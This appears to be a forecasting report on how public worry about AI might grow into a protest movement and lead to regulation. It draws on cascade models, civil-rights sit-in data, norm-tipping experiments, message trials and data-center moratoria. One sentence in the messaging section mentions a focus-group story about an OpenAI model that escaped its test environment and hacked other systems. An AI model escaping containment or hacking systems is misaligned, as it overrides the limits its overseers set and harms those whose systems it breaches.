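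A simple version shows how pressure can build without anyone noticing. A person with discomfort d speaks out when

d > c(S)

where c(S) is the cost of speaking when a share S of the public already does. If c(S) is 10 − 10S, someone whose discomfort is 7 waits until more than 30% have spoken. If bad news raises that discomfort to 9, the threshold drops to 10%, but the person still says nothing. Thresholds can fall like this across a whole society for years. Then a small protest brings out a few people, which makes it safer for the next group, and the government may collapse within weeks.

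After a revolution, the government's collapse looks inevitable. People who had kept quiet describe their old grievances, and historians find plenty of evidence of discontent. Some former supporters of the government say they always opposed it, because that is now the safer thing to say. Most of this evidence wasn't available before the revolution. In countries where no cascade started, similar discontent stays hidden, so historians can't easily see how often it fails to cause a revolution. Kuran applied the argument to the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989.

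The theory's weakness is that hidden opinions can explain almost any surprise once it has happened. To test it, researchers have to measure the opinions beforehand. They can do this with a list experiment, in which half the participants see four statements and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Participants report only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 10% say so when asked directly, another 20% are probably hiding their agreement.

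Kuran's argument that people hide opinions they fear to express fits general worry about AI risk poorly, because about half of Americans tell pollsters that they are more concerned than excited. It may fit better inside AI companies, where employees could fear that speaking up would hurt their careers. It may also fit AI rights, since people who think a chatbot can suffer might expect ridicule for saying so. Support for AI rights could then be higher than direct questions suggest, though some people may also exaggerate their sympathy to seem kind.

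### When randomness makes outcomes more predictable

In Granovetter's model, someone with a threshold of 25 never acts when 24 people have joined and always acts at 25. Real people are less consistent. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced this rule with a probability:

P = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is a person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group that is active, and m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. With m at 0.2, someone with a threshold of 25 has a 50% chance of being active when 25% of the group is, a 27% chance when 20% is, and a 5% chance when 10% is. People who become active can later drop out.

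Macy and Evtushenko found that adding randomness made simulated crowds easier to predict. They simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds for joining had a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the point at which participation in Granovetter's model jumps. When people followed their thresholds strictly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest did not. When behavior was slightly random, every group reached it within 25 steps.

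The reason is that a cascade stalls when nobody left has a threshold low enough to join, and randomness can lead someone to join anyway. In the riot that stopped after one person, two people had thresholds of 2. Under the new rule, each would have a 45% chance of joining a single rioter at the next step, so the lack of anyone with a threshold of 1 would matter much less.

Groups of 1,000 reached full participation in ten steps, but outcomes in groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as with strict thresholds. This was because small groups were more likely to have an unusual mix of people and had fewer people who might act early.

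Randomness had a different effect when people were less interested in taking part. With strict thresholds, these groups reliably failed because too few people were willing to go first. With random behavior, someone occasionally acted anyway and set off a cascade, which Macy and Evtushenko call spontaneous instigation. This made success more likely but harder to predict. Random behavior never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

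National movements may be less predictable than the simulations of large groups suggest. Everyone in these simulations responds to the same total. If people deciding whether to march look mainly at a dozen friends, the results for small groups may be a better guide. The simulated people also act early or late independently of each other, whereas a frightening news story or a police crackdown would affect many people at once. Even where outcomes are predictable, a forecaster needs at least the average and spread of people's thresholds to predict them.

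### The 1960 sit-ins

On February 1, 1960, four Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a Woolworth's lunch counter that served only white people and stayed after staff refused to serve them. Within two months, protesters had held sit-ins in every Southern state except Mississippi. Researchers argued for decades about whether civil rights organizations had planned the sit-ins or students had copied each other, but their studies covered only cities that had sit-ins.

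Andrews and Biggs, in *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion*, published in 2006, corrected this by including all 334 Southern cities with at least 10,000 residents, of whom at least 1,000 were Black. By April 14, 66 of them had held a sit-in. The researchers used event-history analysis, which estimates the daily chance of a first sit-in in each city that hasn't yet had one. With h as the daily chance, the model is

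ln[h/(1 − h)] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a feature of the city or of recent protests elsewhere, and each b is the strength of its effect. The table gives their estimates for a typical city and for the same city with one feature changed. The last column shows what each daily chance would add up to if it stayed the same for the study's 64 days, leaving out Sundays.

| City | Daily chance of a first sit-in | Chance over 64 days |
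|---|---|---|
| Typical city | 0.22% | 13% |
| With an affiliate of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) | 0.43% | 24% |
| With a college chapter of the NAACP | 0.48% | 27% |
| With a chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) | 0.64% | 34% |
| With 425 Black college students instead of 16 | 1.97% | 72% |

The NAACP was by far the largest civil rights organization, but its local membership size had no detectable effect. CORE had chapters in only 12 of the cities and about 7% of the NAACP's income, yet a chapter nearly tripled the daily chance of a protest. Andrews and Biggs conclude that a small group of committed local activists mattered more than a large membership. The SCLC estimate is less certain because it narrowly missed statistical significance. For AI, the findings suggest that a trained local group would be a better sign of coming protests than September's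 surge of sign-ups to PauseAI's British campaign.

The researchers used college athletic associations to look for the influence of friendships between people in different cities, since teams in the same association regularly visited each other's campuses. A sit-in at one college had no clear effect on other cities with colleges in its association. Sports are a crude stand-in for friendship, but the researchers also found no protester who described first hearing about a sit-in from someone they knew in another city.

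Several protesters remembered hearing about sit-ins from newspapers, radio or television. When a sit-in began in a city whose newspaper also circulated elsewhere, the odds of a first sit-in in those other places nearly tripled for the next three days. A new sit-in 10 miles away raised a typical city's daily chance of a sit-in from 0.22% to 0.82%, while one 100 miles away raised it only to 0.29%. Newspapers were also less likely to cover distant sit-ins. White-owned papers opposed the tactic even when they sympathized with the protesters' goals, but readers still learned from their reports that it was spreading.

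These results complicate the case for wide bridges. Centola and Macy suggest that such bridges may explain why movements tend to spread between neighboring places. The sit-ins did spread that way, but local news could produce the same pattern. A newspaper can also supply several examples at once, which a single friend can't. On February 9, after sit-ins had reached three cities, a student leader in Raleigh complained that "we haven't made a move yet," and Raleigh's sit-ins began the next day. Friendships probably mattered more within each city, where students had to persuade each other to take part.

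The researchers could explain where the sit-ins happened better than when they happened. By the model's estimates, Greensboro was the third most likely of the 334 cities to have a sit-in on February 1, behind Tallahassee and Durham. The model would do worse in a real forecast, because the researchers had fitted it to these same sit-ins. When they tried to predict the yearly number of Black protests from long-term factors such as unemployment, NAACP membership and political opportunities, they could not account for the surge in 1960.

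Protest about AI may also spread less easily than the sit-ins did. Segregation gave Black Southerners a strong shared identity, so students could readily see themselves in protesters hundreds of miles away. People worried about AI have no comparable identity, except possibly workers in a profession that AI threatens. A handful of people could also start a sit-in, whereas a march that small looks like a failure.

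### What would have to be measured for AI

Most of the numbers that these models need don't seem to exist for AI.

| Quantity | Used by | What is available for AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who will ever take part | Bass | No reliable estimate |
| How many join on their own and how many through others | Bass | Some counts of turnout and sign-ups, but little on why people joined |
| Thresholds for taking part | Granovetter, Macy and Evtushenko | Apparently nothing |
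| Number of contacts, and how many are active | Watts, Centola and Macy | Apparently nothing for AI protests |
| Opinions that people hide | Kuran | Direct polls, which may miss them |
| Local activists, students and news coverage | Andrews and Biggs | Mostly obtainable from public records and news archives |

The most important gap is thresholds, which are hard to measure before people act. Researchers can estimate them afterwards from the order in which people joined. Granovetter describes how David Dozier tested this approach with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to learn which kinds of women had low thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. His predictions were worse than those from ordinary statistical methods unless women's characteristics explained at least half of the variation in thresholds; above that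 level they were much better, and many were almost perfect. However, some of the characteristics could only have been measured after adoption began, so a real forecast would probably have been less accurate.

Organizers of AI marches could collect similar data by asking newcomers how many of their acquaintances had already marched. Researchers would also have to ask people who stayed at home, because data from marchers would include only thresholds that had been reached. The answers might not apply to other kinds of action, because thresholds depend on the situation. For example, someone who would sign a petition alone might want 50 colleagues to join a strike before taking part.

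Researchers would also have to separate influence from shared reactions. Granovetter borrows the sociologist Max Weber's example of many people opening their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. The jump in Pew's measure of concern between 2022 and 2023 could have been a cascade, but could equally have come from millions of people separately reacting to ChatGPT. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know whether people became worried after their friends did.

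Even without thresholds, the models are useful for interpreting quiet periods. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a country is immune to a mass movement about AI and a 50% chance that it is susceptible, meaning each alarming story has a 2% chance of starting one. If 20 stories pass without a movement, the probability that the country is susceptible falls only to 40%, and the chance that one of the next 20 stories will start a movement is still about 13%. The 2% is invented, but for any small probability, a run of failed triggers is weak evidence that the next one will fail too.

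The models also suggest how to divide probability among protest sizes. If participation tends either to stall early or to spread to most of the people who might join, a forecast for a given date should give most of its probability to small protests, some to very large ones and less to sizes in between. A forecaster who extends a smooth curve from this year's marches will usually put most of the probability around a single intermediate size instead.

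Forecasters can try to predict where protests will happen even if they can't predict when a national wave will begin. They could rank cities now by number of students, presence of trained activists and distance from recent protests, then check the ranking against the data center protests planned for January 2027.

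## Experiments on persuasion, tipping points and protest

Mathematical models of protest need numbers that nobody has measured for AI. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the numbers themselves. They vary one thing, such as the size of a minority or the wording of a message, and randomly assign people to the different versions, so any difference in the results is unlikely to have another cause. Researchers who study real protests can't randomly assign them to cities, so they look for something close to random that affects protests, such as rain.

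### Overturning a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw a picture of the same face. In each round, players were paired at random and each typed a name for the face. Both won 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was. Each group soon settled on one name.

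The researchers had also placed confederates in every group, who now began typing the same new name every round, whatever their partners did. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the players, and all five minorities failed to establish the new name. By the end, an average of only 6% of the other players were using it. In the other five groups, with minorities of 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the other players adopted it. In one matched pair of groups, one extra confederate was enough for the minority to succeed. The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the tipping point in these groups was between 21% and 25%.

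The researchers' model suggests how a quarter of a group can get the other three quarters to adopt a new name. It assumes that players choose the name they have seen most often in about their last 12 rounds, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of choices. If 25% of a group always types the new name, another player has about a 1.4% chance of having seen it in at least seven of those rounds. If 15% do, the chance is about 0.07%, or one-twentieth as high. Players who switch then expose others to the new name, so a large enough minority leads more and more players to switch. With a smaller minority, the players who switch go back to the old name before anyone else follows them.

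Centola and colleagues say that the 25% tipping point is not universal. In their simulations, it rose to about 40% when people remembered their last 100 rounds, and fell below 10% when everyone valued the new convention twice as much as the old one.

There are stronger reasons not to apply the 25% tipping point to a whole country. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, double the laboratory figure, and no mass movement has followed. The confederates acted on their position at every opportunity, which is very different from worrying about AI. Players also didn't care which name won, while AI companies and many of their customers would lose from strict controls. Everyone in a group was also equally likely to meet everyone else, and the simulated tipping point stayed at 24.2% in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 only under that assumption. *Tipping pro-environmental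 norm diffusion at scale* (2021) used a separate model and found that the same intervention could tip a norm, do little or cause a backlash, depending on people's preferences and the cost of changing.

### Leaving a norm when the first to leave pays most

A second experiment comes closer to protest because it made going first expensive. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, brought 1,020 students into a laboratory in 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each round, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then, one by one and at random, students began to earn more from green, until the whole group would have gained by switching. Students whose partners chose the other color paid a penalty that rose with the share of the group choosing that color, so the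 first to leave blue paid the most.

The tipping point is the share of the group that must switch before following them pays off even for someone who expects to have no influence:

tipping point = 0.5 − 0.5(b/p)

Here b is the gain from choosing the color one prefers and p is the largest possible penalty. If b is 40% of p, the tipping point is 30%. People who think they can influence others have lower personal thresholds:

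threshold = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)(b/p)

where γ is the number of rounds by which they expect their own switch to bring the change forward. With b/p at 0.4, someone who expects to save the group one round will switch once 10% have. Someone who expects to save it two rounds has a threshold below zero and will go first.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
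| Large gain | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Students took a poll on which color they preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Students learned what people in other groups preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest supporters of the winning color | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

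The model predicted that groups would switch if the tipping point was below about 35%, and it was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. It also did well when the researchers fitted it to half the conditions and used it to predict the others. These predictions were much more accurate than any made for a real movement, but the researchers had set the gains and penalties themselves.

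The poll result is the most interesting one for AI. The poll didn't change what anyone earned, but it showed students that most of the others also wanted to switch. Faster news rarely helped, probably because it quickly showed the first people to switch that they were alone. These comparisons are imprecise because each condition had only six groups. For five successes out of six, the 95% confidence interval is 36% to almost 100%.

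Americans have learned from polls that many others worry about AI, so some of this effect may have happened already. But people don't know how many others would join them if they marched. The experiment's findings may apply even better to AI companies than to the public. A company that stopped training larger models on its own would put itself at a serious disadvantage, which is why Stop the AI Race asks each company to commit to a pause only if all the others do.

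Most of the students who led a change earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming. A forecaster should therefore consider how many such people care about AI.

### Messages about extinction, jobs and children

Critics often say that warnings about extinction from AI distract from the harm it already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

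The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. An increase of this size would result if about a quarter of readers each moved up one point. Worry about present harms stayed higher than worry about extinction and did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this did not recur in the larger third experiment. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, so a few misleading results were likely. All participants came from Prolific, whose users differ from the general public in their attitudes to AI.

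*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. It gives three reasons why extinction warnings fail: reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. The first reason seems overstated, because Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read extinction headlines became more worried instead of dismissing the danger, though they may have been no more willing to act.

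The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* used maximum difference scaling. Respondents saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a total of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This prevents people from rating everything highly, but it only ranks the messages against each other and doesn't show whether any of them would move people to act. In the abstract, extinction ranks last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranks fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. A single message could also lower the result for a whole theme, as happened with mental health. Messages about jobs did best, but people in focus groups rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

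People are also poor judges of what will motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment with 350,000 Facebook users. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages that told them what to do worked better. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people's ratings of political messages don't necessarily match how persuasive the messages are.

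A trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 avoids some of these problems. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), the trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores mean that the extinction message was about a seventh as effective as the environmental one only if zero on the index stands for no effect.

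More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is a stronger measure than a stated intention, but the total doesn't show which messages caused people to sign. The lab planned eight versions of the survey in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the final trial also had eight, about 430 people read each one, and a difference of less than about six percentage points in signing rates between two versions could easily be due to chance.

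Extinction did badly in both the British and American tests. Jobs did best in the American test but came well behind the environment in the British one. The American test didn't include environmental harm, so campaigners who relied on it would have missed the theme that did best in Britain.

Campaigners may be able to combine several themes in one message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to record their reactions to messages. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story appealed to all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. A controlled experiment comparing this order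 with others would be needed to show whether the order itself mattered.

### What a longer argument can do

Headlines take a minute to read, so their effects may be smaller than those of a full argument. The Harvard event in March 2026 offered about an hour of talk and questions on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The average estimate of existential risk rose by about six points, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows that the change depended heavily on what people already knew.

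| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The result in the expert row comes from two people who lowered their estimates. The other rows fit the idea that people change their views most when they first hear an argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) fits it too, since AI experts who read articles about safety became only slightly more concerned, and the change could have been due to chance. Persuasion should therefore become harder as the arguments become familiar, which is one reason to expect further news about AI to have less effect than ChatGPT's release did.

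The Harvard figures can't show how much the event itself changed people's minds. The audience had chosen to attend, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023. About half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. There was no control group, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for them. The speaker, Nate Soares, is one of the two researchers who reported the results. Organizers could fix the main problem by inviting twice as many people as the hall can hold, admitting half at random and surveying everyone again a month later.

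None of these studies reports whether its effects lasted for weeks or months, and panel studies of other issues suggest that most of the change would fade.

### Popular messages and the largest risks

Even if messages about everyday concerns mobilize more people, campaigners who care mainly about preventing extinction may not get the policies they want by using them. A campaign about children, for example, could lead to a ban on companion chatbots for minors, which wouldn't prevent a developer from losing control of a more capable model.

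*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* responds to this objection by arguing that many protections, such as testing before release, incident reports and outside audits, would help with both everyday and catastrophic harm. It notes that California passed a law on companion chatbots in the same 2025 session as SB 53, the first American law aimed directly at developers of the most advanced models. The shared timing doesn't show that concern about children helped to pass SB 53, and the essay itself says that the path from a narrow harm to broad controls is unproven.

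In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI organizer estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The group tries to keep its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction, but that will become harder if most of its members joined for another reason. A forecaster should therefore estimate a movement's size separately from the chance that it demands controls on the most advanced models.

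### Rain and the Tea Party

The effects of protests are hard to measure because protests usually happen where people already agree with them. If a county has a large rally and then votes for the protesters' party, it might have voted that way anyway. Researchers can use rain to estimate these effects because it keeps some people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics.

Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues used this idea in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). On April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing American tax returns, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the country. The researchers compared places where it rained that day with places that had been about as likely to get rain but stayed dry. The effect of each protester is

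(votes in dry places − votes in rainy places) / (protesters in dry places − protesters in rainy places)

For example, with invented numbers, if dry counties averaged 1,000 protesters and rainy counties 600, and the dry counties later cast 4,000 more Republican votes on average, each additional protester would account for ten votes.

The study found that good weather on the day of the rallies led to a stronger local movement, more public support for Tea Party positions and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies also voted more conservatively. Stan Veuger, one of the researchers, estimated that the movement contributed 3 million to 6 million votes. Republican House candidates received fewer than 45 million in total. Far fewer than 3 million people attended the rallies, so most of the extra votes must have come from people who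 weren't there.

The method assumes that rain on one day in April 2009 affected votes in November 2010 only through the rallies. That is plausible, but rain also worsens a rally's press coverage and reduces volunteer sign-ups, so the estimate is the effect of a successful rally rather than of one more person in the crowd. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties provide far fewer than hundreds of independent comparisons.

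The results fit the view that organization matters more than a single day's turnout, since the rallies helped local groups grow. But the Tea Party worked within one party and was trying to influence an election. Concern about AI is spread across both parties, so even a successful AI rally might not shift votes toward one party.

### Nonviolent and violent protest in the 1960s

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. Protests in which the protesters themselves used violence lowered it. Wasow attributes the difference partly to news coverage, which focused on civil rights when protesters were peaceful, especially if police or mobs attacked them, and on crime and disorder when protesters were violent.

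The estimate for nonviolent protest is weaker than the one for violent protest, because organizers chose where to protest and may have chosen places that were already changing. Riots broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968, but they were less likely where it was raining, so Wasow could use rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protest. He estimates that it moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, and concludes that it probably decided that year's presidential election. The range is wide, but Richard Nixon won the popular vote by less than one point, so even a small shift could have mattered.

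If the same pattern holds for AI, a violent attack by a few opponents could make the movement better known but reduce its influence by shifting news coverage from AI to security. Most disruptive protest is not violent, though, so Wasow's results don't settle what happens when activists block a road or an office door.

### Disruptive tactics

The best recent evidence on disruption comes from climate protest. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which extreme protests reduced support for the activists involved. But compared with moderate protests, they raised people's concern about climate change and their intention to act.

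Researchers who write their own descriptions of protests can influence an experiment's results by making the protesters seem reasonable or ridiculous. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports on a study that used real news coverage. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew a random sample of 100, weighted toward those with more readers. In the preliminary results, reading the articles had mixed but mainly positive effects on attitudes to the environment.

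Polls taken around real protests also show little damage to public support. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* compares three surveys of about 2,000 people each, conducted before, during and after most of a wave of protest by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. The surveys showed no drop in support for climate policies, but surveys of this size could miss a real drop of up to about three points, and other news in those weeks could have hidden one.

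Disruption on behalf of animals has had worse immediate results. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protest could reduce people's concern for animals, support for changing how society treats them and willingness to help. After activists disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, in 2023, Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the treatment of animals had become much more salient but the other signals were mixed. The lab polled the public again six months later and concluded in *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* that the initial backlash had not lasted.

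The animal studies are more relevant to AI rights, which would also need a movement of allies. Activists who disrupted an AI company on behalf of its models might at first make the public less sympathetic to those models. The climate results are probably more relevant to AI risk, where protesters can say they are defending everyone.

Disruptive groups may also help moderate ones. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* found that radical action raised support for moderate organizations working on the same issue. The lab thinks the effect may be strongest in large movements, where people can tell radicals from moderates. Few people know enough about AI protest groups to tell which are radical and which are moderate.

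Much of this evidence comes from one organization, Social Change Lab, which has ties to activism. Its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. The lab has nevertheless published results unwelcome to activists, including the backlash against animal protests. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on protest against AI companies, although Vandeweerdt's method would suit one well.

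### Attitudes, action and votes

The evidence is strongest for attitudes. A few headlines can make people more worried about AI for at least a few minutes, and an hour of argument may have a larger effect on people who are new to the subject. A forecaster could use these results to predict a small rise in concern after a widely reported warning, but not a permanent one.

The evidence on votes is more realistic because it comes from real elections, but the movements studied differ from the AI movement in important ways. Polling data from Britain, Sweden and Germany suggest that disruptive climate protest can move voters toward pro-climate parties, according to Social Change Lab's *Webinar*. Most countries have no equivalent party for people worried about AI. Until one party takes up the issue, protest is more likely to change what candidates of every party say about AI than to change who wins.

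Action is the least studied of the three, and experiments on AI rarely measure anything more demanding than signing a petition. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) collected signatures on real Change.org petitions in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found that people knew little about the subject but were widely pessimistic about AI's effect on work. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that Americans tended to support basic protections for AI systems but tended not to say they would consider demonstrating against the mistreatment of those systems.

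Campaign groups could fill this gap. PauseAI's British branch could divide the tens of thousands of people who signed up in September 2026 into two halves, send one half a message about extinction and the other a message about jobs, then count how many from each came to the next march. If 4% of one half and 5% of the other came, a total of about 13,500 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

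## From public concern to law: when policy windows open

Officials sometimes change the law when hardly anyone is protesting, and they can leave it unchanged despite a large movement. Political scientists have several theories about what opens a policy window, and each gives forecasters something different to watch. Governments acted on AI often enough in 2026 to allow a first test of these theories.

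### Theories of sudden policy change

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government. He described three largely independent processes: officials come to see some conditions as problems; specialists write and revise proposals, often for years; and elections and changes in the national mood alter what politicians will support. A policy window opens when someone can bring a problem, a proposal and favorable politics together. Some windows open predictably, such as when a law expires, while others follow a crisis. Most close soon, because officials feel they have dealt with the problem or have given up on it.

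Kingdon's theory predicts that public concern alone will change little, and that any law that passes will be one people had already drafted. The theory is hard to prove wrong, though, because anyone explaining a law afterwards can find a problem, a proposal and a favorable mood. To test it fairly, researchers have to identify all three before the vote.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a dramatic event alarms people and makes them enthusiastic about a solution, then they lose interest as they learn what it would cost and who would have to pay. Agencies and laws created during the enthusiastic period usually survive, so the best time to act is early. Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people, and are too dull to stay in the news. AI meets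 the second condition, but it has stayed in the news for years, and widespread job losses would hurt more than a minority.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy stays stable for long periods because a small group controls it, and then changes suddenly when outsiders gain influence over it. Their best-known case is American nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, with the support of a congressional committee. From the late 1960s, critics took their case to licensing hearings, courts, state governments and other committees, and press coverage became more hostile. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977. Utilities placed their last reactor orders for decades in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

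A forecaster who accepts this theory would watch for critics finding a new place to be heard. Baumgartner and Jones later found a similar pattern in government budgets, where most yearly changes are tiny, a few are enormous, and moderate ones are rarer than in a bell curve. The safest forecast for any one year is therefore that little will change, but a forecaster who repeats it every year will eventually miss a very large change.

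Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that such trigger events, which he calls focusing events, change policy mainly when organized groups are ready to use them. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 after more than a decade of deadlock over similar bills. Hurricanes have done far more damage than most oil spills, but few groups lobby for better hurricane policy, and Congress has mostly responded with relief money.

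### Why demand falls after a law passes

Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 article. People compare the policy they have with the policy they want, and ask for more only if there is a gap:

R = P* − P

The demand for more policy (R) is the level people want (P*) minus the level they have (P). If people want AI rules with a strictness of 8 out of 10 and the current level is 3, demand is 5. If a new law then raises the level to 6, demand falls to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on government spending, especially on defense.

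In the nuclear data from Koopmans and Duyvendak, Danes and Italians became more hostile to nuclear power as their governments moved away from it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding above, because the two studies measured different things. Someone can still think reactors are dangerous but stop asking for new laws once the government has shelved the reactors. The level of concern that Pew measures could likewise stay near 52% after Congress passes an AI law, even if people have stopped calling their representatives. To detect the effect, pollsters would have to ask repeatedly whether people want more regulation than they have now.

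### Data center moratoria

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first American state to pause new large data centers. Public opposition was already widespread in May, when *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data center built nearby, with 48% strongly opposed. On June 4, the state legislature passed a one-year moratorium by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (Best Law Firms, 2026).

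Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for reelection, didn't sign the bill. Her office called it complex and said it needed more work. *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (Izaguirre, 2026) gives her reasons. She issued an executive order that took effect immediately. The first coordinated national protests came four days later, so they can't have caused the order, though local opposition may have.

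The order is weaker than the bill. The bill covered data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026), while the order starts above 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Supporters of the bill kept campaigning for it after the election. On December 2, Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*, described a rally for the legislation, which was on its way to the governor's desk.

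Kingdon's theory fits New York well. The problem was rising electricity bills, and the political opening was an election in which Democrats wanted to show they could lower the cost of living. The proposal was already familiar because towns and counties had been adopting pauses. Tom's Hardware counted more than 69 jurisdictions with bans that summer (*142 AI data center protests staged in 42 states*, 2026). These local measures also fit Baumgartner and Jones's theory, since opponents with little influence over national AI policy found they could win in front of a county board.

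Maine had nearly acted first. In April its legislature approved a freeze on data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027, with almost unanimous support from Democrats. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, vetoed it. In her office's announcement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she said she supported a moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay. A paper mill there had provided about 22% of the tax base before it closed in 2023. Developers planned a $550 million data center at the site, with more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

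This is the stage of Downs's cycle at which costs become clear, though here it came within weeks and concerned a single town. New York had an easier decision. Developers were seeking grid connections for large projects there, but the state had not yet attracted the biggest data centers, so few places risked losing one they were counting on.

The size of the majorities probably mattered too. Overriding a veto in New York takes 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 assembly members, and both June votes passed those thresholds. Hochul therefore had a reason to offer something even if she disliked the bill. In Maine, the bill's supporters were well short of two-thirds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), and the legislature let the veto stand. Two states are too few, though, to separate the effect of the vote counts from that of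 the project in Jay.

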